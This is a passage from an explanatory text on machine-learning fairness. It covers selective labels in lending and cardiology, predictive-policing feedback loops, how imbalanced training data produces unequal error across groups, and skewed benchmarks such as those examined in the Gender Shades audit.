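Selective labels can also make a fairness correction fail. Equal opportunity, a common correction, sets a separate decision threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. In lending, a "positive" is someone who would repay. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that if a developer matches these rates on people selected by a biased policy, the adjusted thresholds can still disadvantage the group the policy was biased against when they are applied to the whole population.

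Suppose creditworthy applicants in both groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the bank used to accept group A applicants above 40 and group B applicants above 60. To approve 75% of the creditworthy people in each group in its loan records, the bank would set thresholds of 55 for group A and 70 for group B. Among all creditworthy applicants, those thresholds approve 45% of group A and 30% of group B. Group B's scores look higher than group A's in the bank's records because the old policy excluded more of group B's low scorers.

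Kallus and Zhou then trained a model on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. The model predicted whether a search would find a weapon, as if police would use it to choose whom to stop. They set the thresholds so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. They estimated that in the city's population, it would target 11% of innocent White people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent White Hispanic people. Also matching the rates of undetected weapons across groups narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

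These estimates use weights based on police precinct and race. They assume that, within each precinct and racial group, people the police stopped had the same other features as people they did not stop. Those features include officers' reasons for suspicion, so the assumption is hard to believe and the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

Bias in past decisions can also produce a model with the opposite bias. If loan officers accepted group B applicants only when they had unusual strengths that the records omit, those accepted would repay more often than refused applicants with the same record. A model trained on them would overestimate how often group B applicants repay.

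### Heart disease and electrocardiograms

Schubert and colleagues describe models that appeared to rank untested patients in the wrong order. The models used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome. This is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors confirm it by cardiac catheterization, passing a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries.

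The researchers used emergency-department records from one academic hospital. They trained three models on 2,437 visits that led to catheterization to predict whether the patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody had examined these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked the predictions against major cardiac events in the next 30 days.

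The models' AUROC, another name for the c statistic, was between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients. Random ranking would give 0.5, so untested patients with higher scores tended to have fewer cardiac events than those with lower scores.

Schubert and colleagues explain this as collider bias. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors find it by other signs, such as symptoms or blood tests. Suppose 10% of patients have such hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like. When the ECG looks normal, doctors catheterize half of the patients with hidden disease and 5% of the others. Per 100 patients with normal ECGs, they catheterize 5 sick people and 4.5 healthy ones, so 53% of the catheterized patients are sick, compared with about 6% of the rest. If 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs are sick and doctors catheterize nearly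 all of them, a model trained on catheterized patients will predict a higher risk of disease for patients with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones.

In a simulation with known probabilities, even a perfect model of the tested patients had an AUROC of 0.38 among the untested ones. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG alone, made no difference. Weighting that also used the doctors' hidden information raised the AUROC to 0.638, but a real developer rarely has that information. Training only on visible disease also gave an AUROC of 0.638.

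The researchers tested this remedy on real patients. They trained separate models for different diagnoses on ECGs from 13,589 catheterized patients in Chongqing, China, then applied these models to the untested patients at the first hospital.

| Diagnosis used for training | AUROC for cardiac events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
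| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

The pattern mostly fits the explanation, but the NSTEMI model worked even though NSTEMI can also leave the ECG normal. The evidence for a reversal caused by testing is weaker. The main comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, and cardiac events can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. The unstable-angina model already scored below chance (0.402) at predicting cardiac events among catheterized patients. It may have learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, because its training data counted those patients as not having unstable angina. The results still give a hospital good reason not to rely on the 0.77 figure for untested patients.

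### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Police records include crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. If software trained on these records directs the patrols, its predictions affect which crimes enter its later training data.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a crime-prediction algorithm published by the software company PredPol to drug crimes in Oakland, California. Police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents if police had used it every day in 2011.

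That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas then grew.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and its share of the balls is the system's current estimate of that neighbourhood's share of crime. Each day someone draws a ball, returns it and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls and discovery rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next added ball belongs to A is

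$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

The counts appear in this formula because officers discover crime only where the system sends them. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the final split of patrols depends on the starting counts and early luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the neighbourhood with 11% eventually gets all the patrols, though its fair share by crime rate would be about 52%.

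Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues estimated that dividing patrols between two Oakland neighbourhoods in proportion to drug crime would send 56.7% to the one with more of it. Their simulation sent all patrols there when it used only crimes discovered by police. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, their formula gives about 60% of patrols to that neighbourhood, provided that residents report crime at its true rate in both places.

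Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighbourhoods, the system should randomly discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought its predictions close to the correct ratio on average, though they remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if reported and discovered crimes do not reflect true crime rates.

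None of these simulations measured what happened in a city that used the software. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responds to the objection that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum explains that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and acknowledges that the Oakland estimates rest on the assumption that drug crime in an area is proportional to the number of users living there.

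Evidence from real deployments is limited. The Markup (2021) and the news site Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for dozens of American law-enforcement agencies, and found persistent racial and income differences between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. The original crime records could produce that pattern without any feedback. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) reported a randomised trial. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders said their Los Angeles research found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour with the software as without it. This suggests that the software did not worsen existing disparities in arrests there, but it does not show whether existing practice was fair.

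### Ways to recover missing outcomes

A lender can learn about refused applicants by approving some of them at random. If it approves 200 of 3,000 people it would otherwise refuse and 60 default, it can estimate their default rate at 30%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At a loss of $5,000 each, the defaults would cost $300,000 before any profit from the other 140 loans. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* weighs these losses against the value of better decisions later. In its simplest case, the best policy is to be lenient at first and stricter as outcomes accumulate. Randomisation is harder to justify when it means releasing a defendant who seems dangerous or catheterising a patient who seems well.

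Bounds avoid that drawback but are less precise. Suppose a bank accepted 70% of applicants with a certain record, and 10% of them defaulted. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate is 7%, and if all of them would have, it is 37%. Assuming that refused applicants are between one and three times as likely to default as accepted ones narrows the range to between 10% and 16%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases where unrecorded factors influenced the earlier decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead estimates a single figure, assuming that selection depends only on recorded features and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

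De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in some missing outcomes using agreement among experts. If many experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that such cases would have turned out badly. This takes few resources, but it adds any prejudice the experts share to the training data.

Researchers can also follow up people who were not selected, as Schubert and colleagues did with untested patients. This puts nobody at extra risk, but researchers often can observe only a substitute for the missing outcome. For example, a refused borrower may repay a loan from another bank, but at a different interest rate. Detained defendants have no such substitute outcome, because they cannot miss a court date while in custody.

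## How imbalanced training data leads to unequal error

A training set with correct labels and no selection bias can still produce a model that errs more often on small groups. Standard training minimizes average loss, and most of that average usually comes from the largest group.

### Why average loss favours the larger group

Training weights each group by its share of the examples, as an overall accuracy figure does. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B supplies 10%. A change to the model that cuts B's error rate by 8 percentage points but raises A's by 1 point would slightly increase the average error rate, so training will not produce it.

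Imbalanced training data does no harm if one rule suits both groups. It causes unequal error when the groups need different rules and the model can learn only one. In a hypothetical blood test, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The chance of disease rises steadily from 0% to 100% between values of 40 and 60 in group A, and between 50 and 70 in group B. The best cut-off is the value at which the chance of disease is 50%, which is 50 for group A and 60 for group B. Even with its own best cut-off, each group has an error rate of 5%, because some patients with the same test value are sick and others are not.

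A shared cut-off $t$ between 50 and 60 adds $(t-50)^2/20$ percentage points to group A's error rate and $(60-t)^2/20$ points to group B's. If group B makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the average error rate in per cent is

$$5+(1-\alpha)\frac{(t-50)^2}{20}+\alpha\frac{(60-t)^2}{20},$$

which is lowest at $t=50+10\alpha$. The fitted cut-off is the average of the two ideal ones, weighted by group share.

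| Group B's share of the data | Fitted cut-off | Error in group A | Error in group B | Overall error on the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 52 | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 51 | 5.05% | 9.05% | 5.45% |
| 5% | 50.5 | 5.01% | 9.51% | 5.24% |
| 0% | 50 | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The overall error rate falls as group B's share of the data shrinks toward zero. A developer who tests on a random split of the same data would therefore see a lower error rate even as the model gets worse for group B.

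Adding more patients in the same proportions would not change the cut-off. Raising group B's share of the training data lowers group B's error rate but raises group A's. Using a separate cut-off for each group reduces both error rates to 5%.

A shared model can make larger errors for one group than another even when the same rule is right for both. In an example from *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019), random measurement error in a feature makes the fitted line too flat, which pulls predictions towards the population average. This adds the most error for a group whose average is far from the population's. A large group's average is usually closer because the group makes up more of the population.

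### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts. The split relies on a thought experiment in which one trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size.

- Noise is the error that the best possible rule would still make with the available features.
- Bias is the error that arises when the models' usual prediction (their majority vote, for yes-or-no questions) differs from that of the best possible rule.
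- Variance is the error that arises when individual models depart from the usual prediction because their training samples differ.

The gap between two groups is then

$$\left|\Delta_{\text{noise}}+\Delta_{\text{bias}}+\Delta_{\text{variance}}\right|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups in that part.

In the blood-test example, noise alone gives each group an error rate of 5%. With a very large training set and group B at 10%, variance is close to zero, and bias adds a net 4.05 points for group B and 0.05 for group A. ("Net" because, for yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues' formula counts some cases negatively: a model that departs from a wrong majority vote is right.)

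More data from the same source reduces variance, which tends to be larger for the group with fewer examples. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new variables. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, equalising their error rates requires either new information or a model that adds bias or variance for one of them.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training set size on US census records by predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed different shares of high earners among women and men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a gap of about 8 points in false positive rates.

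Some of the remaining error may be noise. Men had a higher overall error rate than women even though they were the larger group, and one method gave noise estimates of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain less about women's pay in these jobs than men's. If so, finer job categories could help more than extra records.

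A small group can have a low error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients.

### A scaling law for group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's error depends on its own number of training examples, $n_g$, and on the total, $n$:

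$$\text{error}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g.$$

The $\sigma_g$ term shrinks only with more data from the group itself, while the $\tau_g$ term shrinks with more data from any group. The constant $\delta_g$ stays the same however much data there is. The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how quickly the returns from additional data diminish. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues had no term for other groups' data.

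If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data is useless and $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, and the model reflects this, $\sigma_g$ is zero. Many cases fall in between. For example, income might rise with education at the same rate in two regions but from different starting levels. Data from both regions helps estimate the rate, but only a region's own data helps estimate its starting level.

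Rolf and colleagues also derive the training shares that minimise average error over the whole population:

$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. With $p=1$ and equal $\sigma_g$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data, or 250 examples out of 1,000 instead of 100. This cuts the small group's $\sigma_g$ term by 60% and raises the large group's by 20%. The sum of the two terms, weighted by population share, falls by 20%. Over-representing a minority can therefore improve overall accuracy, because an added example reduces error more in a group with few examples than in a group with many.

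The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every group, but it often differed between groups when Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, each group's error depended almost entirely on its own data, and doubling that data cut the $\sigma_g$ term by about 30%. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, doubling cut it by only 13%. Data from younger patients barely reduced the error for older ones, although data from older patients helped reduce it for younger ones. For book reviews, online courses and income, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's own. Some of the estimates were extremely uncertain, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them literally.

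Their experiments also show why average error is a poor guide to choosing each group's share of the training data. Across a wide middle range of shares, overall loss barely changed while the losses of individual groups changed considerably.

### Cues that mislead on the minority

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in most of the training data but not in general. To study the problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the make-up of the 4,795 training pictures:

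| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background to identify the bird classifies 95% of these pictures correctly but misclassifies all 240 exceptions.

After standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of groups, it was 97.3% accurate overall but 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four groups. A large network could get this result by relying on the background for most pictures and memorising the exceptions. Memorising those exceptions would not help it classify new ones.

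The researchers then applied a strong penalty that prevented the network from fitting every picture. Its accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while overall test accuracy was still 95.7%. As the average-loss argument predicts, the network got the rare cases wrong when it could not fit everything. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that training methods that give more weight to groups with poor accuracy have since reached 91.4% on the worst group.

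Medical images contain similar cues. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models trained to detect collapsed lungs did worse on patients who had the condition but no drain, and on patients who had a drain but not the condition. The patients without a drain include those not yet diagnosed, who have the most to gain from a correct prediction.

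In both examples, as with the blond men in CelebA, a combination of label and cue is scarce. If a developer balanced Waterbirds by species alone, repeating waterbird pictures until there were as many as landbird pictures, the dataset would still have about nineteen waterbirds on water for every one on land.

### The sex ratio in chest X-ray data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the sex ratio of training data in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 diseases, and trained networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the researchers matched the number of cases of each disease between the sexes. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

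Models trained on one sex had a lower AUROC on the other. With a 25/75 split, average performance on the minority sex was significantly worse than with balanced data. But models trained on balanced data performed about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not detectably reduce performance on women. The general pattern held with three network designs and a second X-ray collection, CheXpert.

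Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity adds information. Diminishing returns could also explain the result, since half of the training set is still more than 24,000 images.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the same two collections with stricter sampling. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays in the data, so they used one per patient. They also preferred images labelled with a disease, because software had extracted the labels from medical reports and the "no finding" label was often wrong.

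The sex ratio of the training data still mattered, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain most of the gaps. In the dataset that Larrazabal and colleagues mainly used, models detected collapsed lungs better in men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, models detected them better in women.

One theory was that breast tissue makes the task harder in women by hiding part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, and the gap remained. They also trained and tested across two image collections. A large gap for collapsed lungs appeared only when they tested on one of the collections, regardless of which one they trained on. Changing the training mix cannot remove a gap that comes from the test images or their labels.

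Models are sometimes more accurate for a group when trained without that group's data. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs on CT scans, using scans of only men or only women. In one dataset, models trained on women outlined men's kidneys about 6% less accurately than models trained on men. But in another, models trained on men outlined women's left kidneys 1.25% more accurately than models trained on women.

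Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of organ shapes and sizes in the training data matters, and that sex captures only part of this variety. In the first dataset, kidney volumes varied more among men (standard deviation 80 ml) than among women (69 ml), so the men's scans may have covered most of what a model needs to learn for women. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it separately.

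Models trained on skin images show a similar asymmetry. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), models did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training data. But a standard model did equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the data, and did better on women only when the data included no men.

### Why some groups' shares matter more than others

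Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a general explanation. They tested models on one task from each of four datasets: separating odd from even handwritten digits coloured red or green, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, detecting malignant lesions in skin images from HAM10000, and recognising toxic online comments from Civil Comments.

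The researchers first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. For each attribute, such as sex or type of scanner, they then made 11 further training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They continued training the model (fine-tuning) on each set, with nine runs per set, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.1 means accuracy rises by 10 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%.

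The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them for models in which fine-tuning could change every layer.

| Dataset | Attribute | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source collection | 0.129 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
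| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 |

Randomly formed groups had slopes of −0.010 in the skin images and 0.008 in the comments, so a slope within about 0.01 of zero is hard to distinguish from chance.

The balance of the sexes in the fine-tuning data mattered for skin images but hardly at all for chest X-rays. The chest X-ray result seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues. But Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained on data from both sexes, so even a group with a 0% share of the fine-tuning data had appeared in earlier training. The effects were much larger when they trained models from scratch.

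They then tested three common explanations for why some groups' shares matter more: the group was rare in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or its labels were imbalanced. None of these predicted sensitivity in every dataset. In the comments, poor initial accuracy and label imbalance both correlated strongly with sensitivity (absolute correlations of 0.93 and 0.95). In the X-rays, only poor initial accuracy correlated with sensitivity, and more weakly (0.52). In the skin images, none of the three did, but that test covered only ten groups and could easily have missed a real relationship.

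#### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from others. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer uses these numbers to make the prediction. If sick men and sick women have similar representations, and healthy men and healthy women do too, the last layer can learn the same rule from examples of either sex. If the representations differ between the sexes, it needs examples from both.

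The researchers measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The researchers compare only cases with the same label, so a difference in how common the disease is does not count as separation.

The coloured digits give the clearest test. A model has to identify the digit but not its colour. Digits below five and the higher digits were about twice as far apart in the representation as red and green digits. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on either range of digits dropped sharply when that range became scarce in fine-tuning, while the share of each colour made almost no difference. The researchers had given both pairs of groups equal shares, equal initial accuracy and balanced labels, so none of the three common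 explanations could explain the difference.

In the other datasets, separation also correlated with sensitivity, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned every layer or trained from scratch. They also tested two large models that other developers had pretrained on more than a million radiology images. With these models, balancing the data by scanner type or X-ray view raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

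#### What the theorem covers

Alloula and colleagues proved part of the hypothesis. Take two models that share a fixed representation but whose last layers were trained on different group mixes. If, for each label, the total variation distance between the groups' representations in the test data is at most $\varepsilon$, then for each group $a$

$$|\text{Acc}'_a-\text{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|.$$

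Here $\text{Acc}'$ and $\text{Acc}''$ are the two models' overall accuracies, with both labels counted equally. The proof uses the fact that, among cases with the same label, the share a model flags in one group is within $\varepsilon$ of the share it flags overall. Applying this to both models gives the $2\varepsilon$ term. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and overall accuracies 1 point apart, a group's accuracy can differ between the models by at most 11 points.

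That limit is loose, given that no slope in the three real datasets exceeded 0.02 when the researchers retrained only the last layer. The theorem guarantees low sensitivity when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee high sensitivity when separation is high, so the evidence for that half of the hypothesis is the correlations. The theorem also doesn't apply when further training changes the representation, although separation stayed roughly constant in practice.

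Measuring $\varepsilon$ is also difficult. The researchers compared the groups on one number in the representation at a time and averaged the results. This method can understate the distance the theorem requires, but small samples tend to inflate the estimate.

Alloula and colleagues tested for cause and effect by adding a penalty during the original training on chest X-rays that pushed the groups' representations together. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. But the slope was already tiny, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have made the model less sensitive to group shares only by removing useful information. They call this evidence preliminary.

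### When balancing can be expected to help

Balancing is most likely to help when the dataset has few examples from a group, accurate predictions for that group require information that other groups' data cannot supply, and the model is flexible enough to use that information. If the model can fit only one rule for all groups, as in the blood-test example, balancing mostly shifts errors from one group to another. That may still be worthwhile if errors for the smaller group are much more frequent or more harmful.

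Exact balance is rarely necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 different mixes of each of four datasets, including a variant of Waterbirds. They scored each model by its average accuracy across groups, weighting every group equally. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better. But every combination of label and cue made up at least about 1.6% of the data in every mix, so the result doesn't support omitting a group.

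New data also has to resemble the cases the model will be used on. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added data from the others. Neither the increase in an ethnic group's share of the data nor the number of its patients added reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. At one hospital, adding 1,000 patients from any other hospital improved accuracy for Black and White patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

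Accuracy was lower when the share of patients the model flagged was further from the share who had the outcome. Part of this link is automatic, since a model that flags 30% of a group when 20% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Still, the link matters in practice because training on patients from a hospital with a different death rate can shift a model's predictions in the wrong direction, even if those patients belong to the group the developer wants to help.

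A small pilot can show whether changing the mix of groups in the training data is worthwhile. Rolf and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error on the genre with the higher error than equal shares or population shares did, without raising overall error, though the results varied considerably between trials.

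## Benchmarks with the same gaps as the training data

A benchmark is a fixed test set that developers use to compare models. If groups that are scarce in the training data are also scarce in the benchmark, it hides some of a model's errors and can lead developers to choose the worse model.

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's cases come from group B. Model 1 errs on 2% of group A and 30% of group B, and model 2 errs on 3% of group A and 12% of group B.

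| Group B's share of cases | Model 1's error rate | Model 2's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the benchmark) | 3.40% | 3.45% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 16% | 7.5% |

Model 1 scores higher on the benchmark, but model 2 is better overall wherever group B makes up more than 1 in 19 cases, because it is 1 percentage point worse than model 1 on group A and 18 points better on group B.

Developers make this kind of choice many times, keeping each change that raises the score. Group A has nineteen times the weight of group B here, as in the first section's example, so repeated tuning mostly favours group A, even if nobody trains on the benchmark itself.

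### Test sets drawn from damaged data

The missing cases need not belong to a recognised group. In *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026) study data in which cases with the rarer label (the "minority" of the title) are missing more often from some regions of the data than from others. In their bankruptcy example, small firms that fail often vanish from the records, while those that survive remain.

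This is selection on the outcome, which multiplies the true odds by some factor, as when sick people were five times as likely to enter the data in the earlier example. Under localized minority imbalance, the factor varies with the features, so no single adjustment corrects the odds. Suppose 10% of small firms and 5% of large firms fail, and the only records missing are those of four in five small firms that failed. Small firms then appear to fail at a rate of 2.2%, less than half the rate for large firms. A test set drawn from the same records would show the same false ranking. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the true odds cannot be recovered from the records alone, because many combinations of true odds and distortion produce the same data.

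Their experiments used eight roughly balanced datasets with about 2,000 to 8,000 cases each. They set aside intact test sets, then deleted 95% of the positive cases from the training data, mostly those with low values of a randomly chosen feature. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. Across five types of model, the average score on the intact test sets fell from 0.91 after training on intact data to 0.35 after training on damaged data. Random deletion would also have caused part of this drop, because so few positive cases remained.

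In regions of the data where few cases were missing, models trained on damaged data scored higher than models trained on intact data. They did much worse where many cases were missing, and worse overall. On a test set that came mostly from the well-recorded regions, the models trained on damaged data would therefore rank first. In a second experiment, Hosseininasab and Shugan drew the test sets from the damaged data, as developers ordinarily do. Models that closely fitted the surviving cases scored higher on these test sets than models that worked better on the whole population.

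The choice of metric also mattered. Methods for correcting the imbalance differed widely in MCC but had similar AUROCs. Since AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, much of the damage may have come from a poorly placed cutoff between no and yes predictions.

Hosseininasab and Shugan also propose a correction that divides the data into regions, trains a model on each region's negative cases together with all the positive ones, and averages the models' predictions. Its average MCC was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the best existing methods. When the deletions were random, however, existing methods did better. The right correction therefore depends on why cases are missing, and a developer needs outside evidence to find out. For bankruptcies, the developer could follow up firms that disappeared from the records. All the deletions in these experiments were simulated, so the results show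 possible errors without measuring how often they occur in practice.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit prompted by a skewed benchmark, examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Matching a face to an identity is a separate task with its own pattern of errors. The audit began with the benchmarks that researchers were using for faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of celebrity photographs, was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One team had reported 97.35% accuracy on it for face recognition, without a breakdown by race or gender.

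The US government had released a newer benchmark, IJB-A, that was meant to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in IJB-A and Adience, a benchmark for guessing gender and age, by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

| Benchmark | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
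|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark contains official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high proportions of women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Parliamentarians were also convenient subjects because their identities are public and government websites offer their photographs under permissive licences.

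Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of labels that were off by one type. The labellers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, using only the two categories the commercial products offered.

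In April and May 2017, the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

| Company (2017) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

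(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision but discusses it as the share of each group that a product misclassified, which is also how the later re-audit calculated it.)

Separate error rates for gender and skin type would have hidden part of the pattern. Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but its 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole would, taken alone, suggest a general problem with darker skin.

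IJB-A would have hidden most of the problem. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rates within each group, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% and Microsoft's about 2%. The three companies would have ranked in the same order. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark doesn't match any country's population either, so its overall error rates don't estimate performance in use. But each of its four groups has at least 270 people, which is enough to measure large gaps.

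The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and of comparable resolution. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but if the true error rate for them were above 10%, the product would probably have misclassified at least one.

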